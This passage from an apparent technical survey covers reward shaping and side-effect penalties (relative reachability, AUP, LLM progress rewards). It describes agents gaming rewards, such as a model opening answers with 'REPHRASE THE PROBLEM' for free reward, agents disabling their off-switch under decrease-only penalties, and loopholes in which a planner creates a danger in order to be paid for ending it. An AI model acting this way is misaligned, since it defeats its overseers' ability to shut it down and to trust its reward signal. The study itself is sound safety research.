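Once the solution is finished, the helper has nothing left to write, so V^μ(s_N) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rewards therefore add up to the outcome minus the helper's initial chance of solving the problem, which is the same for every solution. If the designer multiplies these rewards by α and adds them to the outcome reward, the return is

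(1 + α) × outcome − αV^μ(s₀),

which ranks policies exactly as the outcome alone does.

This result assumes that γ is 1, that the helper stays the same throughout a solution, and that the value of a finished solution is its true outcome. Errors in the intermediate values cancel if the value added on reaching a step is the same as the value subtracted on leaving it. If a network were trained to predict advantages directly, its errors would not be guaranteed to cancel. Setlur and colleagues instead train their network to predict success rates, then subtract one predicted rate from another.

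The total is safe, but it gives a policy-gradient algorithm no new information on average. If the algorithm credits a step with all the progress from that point on, the extra credit is α times the outcome, minus αV^μ(s). The αV^μ(s) term depends only on the state before the step, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update. The average update is therefore (1 + α) times the update from the outcome reward alone.

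Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with only its own progress, in addition to the model's own chance of success:

Q^π(s,a) + αA^μ(s,a),

where π is the policy of the model in training. A useful step in a failed solution can now receive positive credit. But the later terms that would have cancelled this credit are missing, so the invariance guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the model would succeed 50 per cent of the time after one step and 40 per cent after another. The first step leaves the helper's chance unchanged, while the second raises it by 0.1. With α at 5, the best setting for the smaller model they trained, the credits are 0.5 and 0.9, and training favours the worse step.

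Their theory addresses this risk with a different kind of guarantee, a lower bound on how much one small update improves the model. The bound is higher when the helper distinguishes clearly between the model's possible steps and doesn't disagree too much with the model about which are better. A helper identical to the model adds nothing, because the update is the same as with outcome rewards. A helper that can solve the problem from any state, or from none, also adds nothing, because no step changes its chance of success.

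The helper can also be the model itself, given several attempts. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of success after one step and a 20 per cent chance after another, its chances of succeeding at least once in four attempts are 34 and 59 per cent, which makes the better step easier to recognize. With 32 attempts, the chances are 97 and 99.9 per cent, and the difference nearly disappears. In experiments that used progress scores to guide a search through possible solutions, four attempts worked best.

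When Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were trained on MATH with reinforcement learning, progress rewards gave over 7 per cent higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The best helper for both models was a 2-billion-parameter model, even though both soon outperformed it.

When the model was rewarded for the helper's success rate, Q^μ, instead of its progress, it learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step that earns a positive reward without changing the helper's chances. In this method the two rewards differ only by V^μ(s), which depends on the state but not on the step taken, so they would give the same update if the algorithm could compare every possible step. With a limited number of samples, this offset adds noise, and the model settled on the trivial opening and never recovered.

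### A potential that predicts length

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how much of an answer remains. If l tokens remain, the target is −(1 − γˡ), which is close to −1 far from the end and 0 at the end. A designer could use these predictions to penalize every token, but the model would then give up some accuracy for shorter answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the objective. They also propose using the prediction as a potential, which keeps the original objective if the potential is fixed, its final value is 0 and the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the task.

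The condition on the discount factor matters here because language-model training often uses no discounting. Suppose the network uses a γ of 0.99 and predicts perfectly. In a 100-token answer, each token brings the model one token closer to the end and earns γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = 0.01. Another answer takes a shortcut on its first token, leaving only 50 more. That first token earns 0.243 and each of the others earns 0.01. With discounting, both answers earn a total of 0.634. If the training algorithm sums these rewards without discounting, the long answer earns 1 and the short one about 0.74, so a term meant to encourage progress towards the end favours the longer answer. The designer can avoid this by adding Φ(s') − Φ(s) instead, even if the network learned its predictions with discounting.

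Zhang and colleagues warn that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes during training. The predicted length depends on the model's behavior, so a designer may want to keep updating the prediction network as the model learns. Zhang and colleagues recommend training the network first and then freezing it. Müller and Kudenko, who updated their image-based potential throughout training, say the guarantee still holds when the potential changes.

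These positions are compatible, because the guarantee covers changing potentials only if successive terms still cancel. A training program can ensure this by scoring each complete solution with one saved copy of the network. If it updates the network partway through a solution, the mismatch described earlier for novelty potentials can recur, and the model can earn extra reward by reaching states whose scores are about to fall. Zhang and colleagues tested their network only on controlling and predicting answer length, so the effect of their potential on reinforcement learning is unknown.

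### Theorem provers and agents

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) replaces the process reward model with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. If the whole proof is valid, every tactic gets a reward of 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get −0.05 and the rest get −0.1.

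In an appendix, Kim and Yun write these rewards as differences in a potential, which they construct backwards from the end of each proof. Any sequence of rewards can be written this way if each proof has its own potential. The unproved theorem would have a potential of −4 in a valid proof with four tactics, but 0.3 in a failed proof with four tactics and an error in the third. Both proofs start from the same state, and the shaping theorem requires that state to have a single potential. Kim and Yun say they offer no formal guarantee and present the potential only as a way to interpret their rewards.

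Like Setlur and colleagues, they credit each tactic with its own reward and not with later ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with their method solved 57.1 per cent of the problems in MiniF2F, a set of formal maths problems, within 32 attempts. The share was 55.7 per cent with outcome rewards alone and 55.3 per cent when they summed later rewards. Results varied by about a percentage point between runs, so the evidence for an improvement is modest. The method also gives little guidance about valid steps that make no progress towards a proof. On one olympiad problem, the model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation and then called a tactic that couldn't handle the problem, and only that last tactic received the larger penalty.

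For agents that use tools, *TACO* (2026) rewards the change in potential between two states. A state's potential is the outcome reward of a test answer from that state. *TACO* calls the shaping theorem a "soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". One reason is that the test answer only approximates the state's value. Another is that the training program applies the signal to whole trajectories and normalizes it within groups, as in GRPO, instead of adding an exact potential difference at each step.

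In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a controller that decides when a language model should search, use a tool, check its work, revise or submit. They restate the shaping theorem for this setting and prove that a bonus for an operation such as checking can change the best policy. For example, an agent with time for only one more operation should submit work worth 0.8, but a bonus of 1 for checking would make it check and submit nothing. In their experiments, they avoided the problem by setting the potential to 0 everywhere and rewarding only the quality of the final result.

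A step reward can also be safe for a particular task without being a potential difference. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) prove in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* that maximizing the step rewards preserves the best outcome if and only if, after every history, every action that is best for the step rewards is also best for the outcome. If an action that is worse for the outcome ties for the highest step reward, the agent may choose it. A designer has to know the best actions to check this condition, as with the widest class of safe changes that Skalse and colleagues describe. Wu and colleagues could calculate them because they used a small task in which an agent pays for noisy clues and then guesses a hidden answer. They used potential-based shaping as a comparison.

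Added rewards can work well in practice even without a guarantee that they leave optimal policies unchanged. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward programs for agents in small grid worlds, and they state that these programs have no such guarantee. A common fault was a bonus that the agent could collect repeatedly. After short test runs, the language model received a report of likely faults and revised its program up to three times. In a version of DoorKey, agents succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time with the revised rewards and 2.3 per cent with no added reward. In a task with lava, agents did better with no added reward, succeeding 64.4 per cent of the time rather than 54.4 per cent. Much of the benefit may have come from telling the language model about common faults. When it also had this advice while writing the first version,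 revising the program made no statistically significant difference in any of six comparisons.

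## Side-effect penalties tested on a vase and a sushi dish

A side-effect penalty is meant to change what an agent does, unlike most of the additions described so far, which were meant to help it learn without changing what it should do. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase in its path, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. The designer could add penalties for breaking vases, spilling paint and injuring people, but nobody can list every kind of damage in advance.

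Researchers have therefore looked for one penalty that covers damage in general. The main proposals penalize the agent for changing what it could still achieve afterwards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) justify this in *Conservative Agency* by pointing out that designers often discover a mistake in a reward only after watching the agent. If a factory robot has already wrecked the machinery by then, the correction comes too late. The robot can't know what the corrected reward will be, but wrecked machinery makes many goals harder to reach. A robot that keeps many goals within reach will therefore probably keep the right one too.

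A penalty for irreversible effects is more flexible than a ban on them. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it can't break the eggs. With a penalty of the right size, the agent will break eggs when the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it won't break a vase just to save a few seconds by walking through it.

Such a penalty is designed to fail the trajectory-sum test, because careful policies should lose less reward to it than careless ones. However, it can also favour unwanted behaviour.

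### Two ways to measure lost options

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) divides the design of a penalty into two choices. The designer picks a comparison state s', which represents how things would otherwise be, and a measure of how much the actual state s differs from it.

One simple penalty measures how hard it is to get back to the comparison state. The reachability R(x;y) of state y from state x is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. Without discounting (γ = 1), this is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. The penalty is 1 − R(s;s'). It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so it is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

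Relative reachability corrects this by counting all the states that have become harder to reach:

d(s;s') = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s';x) − R(s;x), 0),

where x runs over all |S| states. Take a robot that can stand in two places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken. There are eight states, and without discounting the robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. After it breaks one vase it can reach four, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach two, and the penalty is 0.75. In a room with more vases, each further breakage would add half as much as the one before, so the tenth would add only about 0.001.

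Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Q_i(s,a) is the most the agent could earn from auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with the no-op ∅:

Penalty(s,a) = Σᵢ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|.

The agent's reward is R(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a)/Σᵢ Q_i(s,∅), where λ sets the strength of the penalty and dividing by the sum removes the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards. If three auxiliary values are 10, 6 and 4 after doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 after the action, the penalty is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. With λ = 0.67, the reward falls by 0.67 × 4/20 = 0.134.

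Krakovna and colleagues write both measures as a value-difference penalty,

Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s') − Vₓ(s)),

in which x runs over states or auxiliary rewards and wₓ is a weight. Relative reachability uses f(d) = max(d, 0), which counts only decreases. AUP uses f(d) = |d|, which counts increases as well. In the example with three auxiliary rewards, a decrease-only penalty would be 3 instead of 4. Penalizing an agent for gaining abilities looks strange, but it makes a difference when the agent can disable its off-switch.

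Both measures depend on what the agent itself could do, so an injury to a bystander raises the penalty only if it also changes the agent's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts such measures with protecting the person the agent is supposed to look after.

### Why an agent would take the sushi

The most obvious comparison state is the starting state. It works as long as only the agent's actions change the environment. To show what happens otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each action, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

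Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish exists. The penalty is measured against the starting state, so it applies to this loss even though the agent didn't cause it. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which is interference. It would have the same incentive to stop the hands of a clock or anything else that changes by itself.

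### Why an agent would put the vase back

The designer can avoid interference by comparing the actual state with the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. The person would also eat the sushi in that case, so the agent has no reason to stop them.

A second conveyor belt, carrying a vase that will break at the end, shows the drawback. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase now counts as a deviation. If the penalty for this deviation is 2 per step and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase off the belt adds up to a penalty of 30. By putting it back, the agent avoids most of that penalty and keeps the 50. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

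Another approach, stepwise inaction, compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase once, in the same step in which it earns the reward. From then on, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent can't avoid any penalty by putting it back. AUP uses this comparison, as does *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which penalizes only harmful changes.

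### The first gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three comparison states on both belts and on a third grid, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it right, where the agent can still move it.

The researchers trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. For each design, the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one that scored best on a measure of safe performance hidden from the agent. The results therefore show each design at its best. Designers may not be able to tune the penalty this well in practice, because if they had such a measure, they could use it as the reward.

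| Comparison state, with relative reachability | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| State if the agent had never acted | Yes | Only if undiscounted and decrease-only | Yes |
| State if the agent had skipped its last action | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exception in the middle row arises because taking a vase off a belt is reversible. The agent could still put it back, so without discounting it has lost no options and receives no penalty. With discounting, the longer time needed to reach states with a broken vase counts as a loss. With a penalty on all change, the agent is penalized for gaining access to states with an intact vase.

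The simple penalty for being unable to return to the comparison state failed on the box with every comparison state. After either push, the agent is on the other side of the box and can't restore the original position, so both routes receive the maximum penalty. For a similar reason, this penalty did no harm in the sushi restaurant when the comparison state was the starting state. The agent can't reach that state whatever it does, so the penalty doesn't affect its choice.

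### Five tests of AUP

Turner and colleagues used five small grids. In four of them, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, and in the fifth it earns 1 for rescuing a vase from a belt. A side effect subtracts 2 from a performance score that the agent never sees. The side effects are pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, putting the rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

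The agents had 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67. Most planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The researchers then changed one feature of AUP at a time.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
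| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the grid | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passes the vase and pallet tests, so the penalties cause the failures in those two columns.

The table doesn't show that random auxiliary rewards are better than reachability, because the relative-reachability agent also differed from AUP in two other design choices. It compared its state with the one it would be in if it had never acted, and it counted only decreases. Each of those choices also made AUP fail a test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's choices. The more surprising result is that the auxiliary rewards hardly need to resemble what the designer wants,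 since five random ones were enough on the crate grid.

In these grids, the agent never finishes if the penalty strength λ is above 1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly λ. At the default λ of 0.67, the agent nets 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that the range of useful values may be very narrow. If so, a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to causing damage.

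### The off-switch

In the off-switch grid, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. Two steps are too few to reach the goal, so the best outcome is for the agent to allow the shutdown and receive no reward.

An agent that does nothing is soon switched off, and its auxiliary values all drop to zero. If it disables the switch, it can keep pursuing every auxiliary reward, so the values rise. A decrease-only penalty doesn't count this rise, so the agent disables the switch to collect its reward. AUP penalizes a rise as heavily as an equal fall, so it treats disabling the switch as a very large side effect.

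Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when the penalty compared the agent's effects with what would have happened had it never acted. Agents disabled the switch if the penalty counted only decreases and left it alone if it counted all change. They add that this result depends on shutdown ending the episode, and it did not hold in another grid, where an interrupted agent just got stuck. However, counting all change also makes the agent reluctant to bring about improvements.

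The two papers report different results for penalties that compare outcomes with the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues report that all agents with these penalties left the switch alone, whereas the AUP version in the table disabled it. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best-performing strength for each design, while Turner and colleagues kept the strength, λ, at 0.67 and note that their agent left the switch alone when λ was above 1.

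### Looking ahead by doing nothing

Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break whether or not the agent acted in that step, so the agent is never penalized for it.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. A model of the environment simulates what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and what would happen if it did nothing from the start. The vase breaks in one simulation and not in the other, so the agent pays when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a discounted average over all later times,

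(1 − γ)(Vₓ(s_t) + γVₓ(s_{t+1}) + γ²Vₓ(s_{t+2}) + …),

where the states after s_t are those the agent would pass through by doing nothing.

In the off-switch test, AUP without a rollout compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then disabling it, since that is best for the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues calculate that if the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, the penalty is only 1. With a proper comparison it would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The agent without a model fails the test because it can't run a rollout.

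Rollouts also work properly only when doing nothing is sensible. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues add the case of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, it does nothing after take-off, so the penalty reflects a fall even if the agent would have landed safely. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy after the action instead.

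### A definition of interference

Work up to 2019 described interference by example. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defined it formally. The definition sets the task reward to zero and uses a default policy, such as always doing nothing, as the baseline. W_π is the expected discounted total of the added reward under a policy π. The added reward creates an interference incentive if some policy has a higher W than the default policy.

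This is a one-sided version of the trajectory-sum test. No policy's total may exceed the default's, but the totals can differ, whereas potential-based shaping requires them to be equal for all policies.

Their own added reward gives the agent credit for being able to complete a future task, which is to reach a randomly chosen state. A task n steps away is worth γⁿ, and the agent receives the average over all tasks, multiplied by 1 − γ at ordinary steps and by 1 at the end of an episode. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for tasks that need an intact one.

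In its basic form, this reward creates an interference incentive. A simplified sushi restaurant has two states, "dish" and "eaten". By default the dish is eaten at the first step, but the agent can prevent this indefinitely. In this example, γ is 0.9 and each state has a probability of one half of being the goal of the future task. While the dish exists, the agent can reach "dish" in zero steps and "eaten" in one, so the average value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. Once the dish is gone, the agent can reach only "eaten", so the value is 0.5. Protecting the dish forever earns a total of 0.95, and letting the person eat earns 0.545.

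To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy from the start. The real agent is rewarded for a future task only if both agents could have completed it, so the value of a task is γ raised to the power of the time the slower agent needs. In the example, the reference agent can't bring back the eaten dish, so the real agent gets no reward for preserving it. Protecting the dish is now worth 0.5, less than the 0.545 for leaving it alone.

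In deterministic environments, no policy can earn a higher total across tasks than the default policy. If the real agent needs n steps to complete a task and the reference agent needs n', the value is γ^max(n,n'), which can't exceed γ^n'. An agent that follows the default policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly γ^n' for every task. In this setting, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability measured against never having acted.

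Randomness in the environment complicates the guarantee. Suppose that 10 per cent of the time a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should let the person do this, but should avoid breaking the vase the rest of the time. It would need to know which case it is in, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to arrange that outside a simulator.

Their experiments used the sushi and box grids, a task with a vase on the shortest path to the goal, and puzzles in which the agent collects coins among movable boxes. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode.

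| Added reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Two boxes stuck | Three boxes stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

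The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle them, but its agents still left about one box per episode where it could not be moved. The researchers set the reward's strength to the highest value that still let the agent do its task, this time without using a hidden safety score.

### The open door

The reference agent brings back offsetting, which none of those grids tested for. Once the agent has rescued a vase and collected its reward, it can again gain by returning to the state the default policy would have produced. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because they think some offsetting is desirable, and they give an example in which stepwise comparison goes wrong.

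An agent has to leave the house to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A rollout shows this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so walking away adds no further penalty. If the penalty counts all change, closing the door adds a penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. With a penalty of 3 for the vase and none for anything else, the totals are as follows.

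| Comparison | Leaving the door open | Closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, decreases only | 3 | 3 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, all change | 3 | 6 |
| Never having acted | 3 per step once the vase is broken | 0 |

Closing the door takes an extra step, so under either stepwise penalty the agent leaves it open.

An agent should close the door it opened but should not undo its rescue of the vase on the belt. According to Krakovna and colleagues, this is because saving the vase was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was only a means to it. They suggest building this distinction into the task reward by rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue.

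Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage. They add that many tasks have no distinct state of completion, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model of the task to separate the consequences of reaching the goal, which the agent should leave alone, from everything else, which it may undo.

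In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent could then open and close a door within one plan, but it would have no reason to reverse a change it made long ago that people may now rely on.

### SafeLife

All these grids are tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test environment and said that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before they could work in settings with so many changing states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and earns points for creating or removing certain cells. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect its reward and are easy to destroy by accident.

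Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single auxiliary reward. They trained a neural network to compress images of the game into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent first learned how much of this reward it could obtain from each position, then learned its task with the AUP penalty. They compared it with PPO agents that had no penalty, and measured side effects as disturbance to the green cells beyond what would have happened naturally.

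| Task | AUP's task reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Remove cells | Similar | About 75% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Agents given a cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, did better than AUP agents on side effects in two of the three tasks where little moved by itself, and about as well in the third. They earned less reward in all three. In the task where new cells appear at random, they wandered and usually earned nothing.

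It is unclear why AUP worked as well as it did. Performance was poor with four or eight auxiliary rewards, whereas more had been better in the small grids. AUP agents also learned faster than PPO agents in some tasks, and Turner and colleagues wondered whether the penalty was acting as a shaping reward. The penalty isn't a potential difference, so the shaping theorem doesn't cover it. Its strength had to be about right, as Lindner and colleagues later warned. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agents more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training.

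### From auxiliary rewards to language-model judges

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP for language models, making it one of five objectives in strict order of priority. The agent must first defer to people, then keep its off-switch working, then tell the truth, then limit its impact, and only then do its task. The impact term compares the agent's beliefs about a set of auxiliary measures before and after its action. Nayebi proves that an optimal agent with these priorities waits for human approval and leaves the switch working. In the one-step version, doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so the three comparison states are the same and neither interference nor offsetting can arise.

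Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the auxiliary values with scores from other language models. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s,a) − λ Σᵢ |q_i(s,a) − q_i(s,a₀)|,

where U is its own score for the action, q_i is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default. After every step, a controller raises λ if the action did harm and lowers it slightly if it didn't. They prove that the long-run rate of harm ends up at or below a target the designer chooses, provided that the default action is always safe and that the controller learns whether each action did harm.

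The test used two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the option with the fewest ethical violations.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
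|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

Violations stayed close to their targets, with little loss of performance in one game and a considerable loss in the other. The method also kept the rate of sabotaged code near its targets in a programming test. But another call to Sonnet counted the violations, and the method used those counts both to select the default action and to determine when the controller tightened. The results therefore depend on that model correctly identifying harm.

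Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP on a grid where wildlife is plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. In one 70-step summer run, an AUP agent with a fixed λ did more harm than the adjustable agent (88 against 61) and stood still for longer. In winter, the adjustable agent visited more squares than the fixed-λ agent (36 against 19) but did nearly three times as much harm (55 against 19). Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off. It occurs because their method aims for a fixed rate of harm, so the controller loosens the penalty whenever harm is below the target.

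Other developers label actions instead of measuring their impact. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites relative reachability as earlier work on the same concern. Its system labels each software tool a language model can use by whether it only reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as irreversible because the recipients will have read it. The model must ask the user before any irreversible action. Small models learned this rule for the tools they trained on, but they tended to associate it with those tools' names and often failed to ask before using a new tool that was just as destructive.

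## How an agent can choose the states in which a penalty is measured

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares each action with doing nothing in the same state. The agent's earlier actions determine that state, so an agent that plans ahead can look for or create states in which the comparison gives a smaller penalty.

### Three parts of the AUP difference

Take one auxiliary reward r_i, with optimal values V_i and Q_i. The AUP penalty is the absolute size of Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅). Its workings are easier to see in the signed difference, which a designer could add to the reward to pay the agent for gaining options and charge it for losing them. By definition, Q_i(s,a) is the expected value of r_i + γV_i(s'), where s' is the next state. Adding and subtracting V_i(s) gives

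Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅) = E[r_i] + E[γV_i(s') − V_i(s)] + (V_i(s) − Q_i(s,∅)).

The first part is the auxiliary reward itself. The second is potential-based shaping with V_i as the potential, so if the agent discounts by the same γ, it adds up to −V_i(s₀) over a trajectory, whatever the agent does. The third is a state-dependent offset equal to the amount the agent would lose on the auxiliary task by doing nothing for one step, which is never negative.

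A myopic agent compares actions only within its current state, where they all have the same offset, so the offset can't affect its choice. A planning agent can seek out states with a large offset, just as the coding assistant could choose a blank file to collect the bonus attached to it.

### Creating a danger in order to end it

Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that begins with a vase intact, and γ is 0.9. In state S the vase is safe, and it stays safe if the agent does nothing. The action "arm" moves the vase to the edge of a shelf, which is state H. In H, the action "hold" returns the vase to safety in state S, but if the agent does nothing, the vase falls and breaks.

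From either state, the agent can keep the vase intact forever, so V_i is 10 in both. In H, holding is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and doing nothing is worth 1, because the vase lasts only one more step. In S, arming and doing nothing are both worth 10. The offset is therefore 0 in S and 9 in H.

An agent rewarded with the signed difference receives 9 for each rescue and no penalty for creating the danger. The rescue comes one step after the arming, so each round is worth 8.1 at its start, and repeating it forever is worth 8.1/(1 − 0.81), or about 42.6.

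| Course of action from S | Auxiliary reward | Shaping | Offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase alone | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm, then let it break | 1.9 | −10 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Arm and rescue forever | 10 | −10 | 42.6 | 42.6 |

The shaping column is the same in every row, as the theorem requires. Each step of the endless cycle still has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward, because the theorem fixes only the total from a given starting state.

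In the second row, breaking the vase reduces the agent's auxiliary reward by 8.1, but passing through H adds an offset of exactly 8.1. The signed difference therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking the vase.

Taking the absolute value, as AUP does, or counting only decreases removes the profit from endless rescues. Neither makes the agent pay for the broken vase. (The figures below leave out AUP's scaling and use a penalty strength of 1.)

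| Course of action from S | Signed reward | Absolute penalty | Decrease-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm, then let it break | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm and rescue once | +8.1 | −8.1 | 0 |
| Arm and rescue forever | +42.6 | −42.6 | 0 |

With the absolute penalty, the agent receives a penalty of 9 when it rescues the vase and none if it lets the vase fall. If arming the vase once brings a task reward of 1, the best plan is to arm it and let it break. Overman and Bayati say the absolute value helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. In H, it also gives the agent a reason not to save the vase.

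An inaction rollout fixes part of this problem, because the agent is then penalized when it sets the vase up to break. But an absolute penalty penalizes the agent again when it rescues the vase, as it did when the agent closed the front door.

The designer could also remove the offset by subtracting V_i(s) instead of Q_i(s,∅). The totals for the first three courses of action would then be 0, −8.1 and 0, as a designer who cares about the vase would want. However, only the auxiliary reward and the shaping term remain, so this amounts to giving the agent the auxiliary reward as a second task. Turner and colleagues draw their auxiliary rewards at random, so an agent with this term would pursue random goals. Comparing with the no-op avoids that, because an agent that does nothing then incurs no penalty, but it also produces the offset.

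### The winding road

The agent on the winding road is in a state like H at every bend. Doing nothing there would mean a crash, so Q_i(s,∅) is low, and this loophole lets the agent spill coffee without a penalty.

In the vase example, the absolute penalty makes the problem worse. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that begins with coffee in the cup, the auxiliary value is 10 for steering carefully, and 1 for either steering and spilling the coffee or doing nothing and crashing. A decrease-only penalty is 0 for both ways of steering, while an absolute penalty is 9 for keeping the coffee in the cup and 0 for spilling it.

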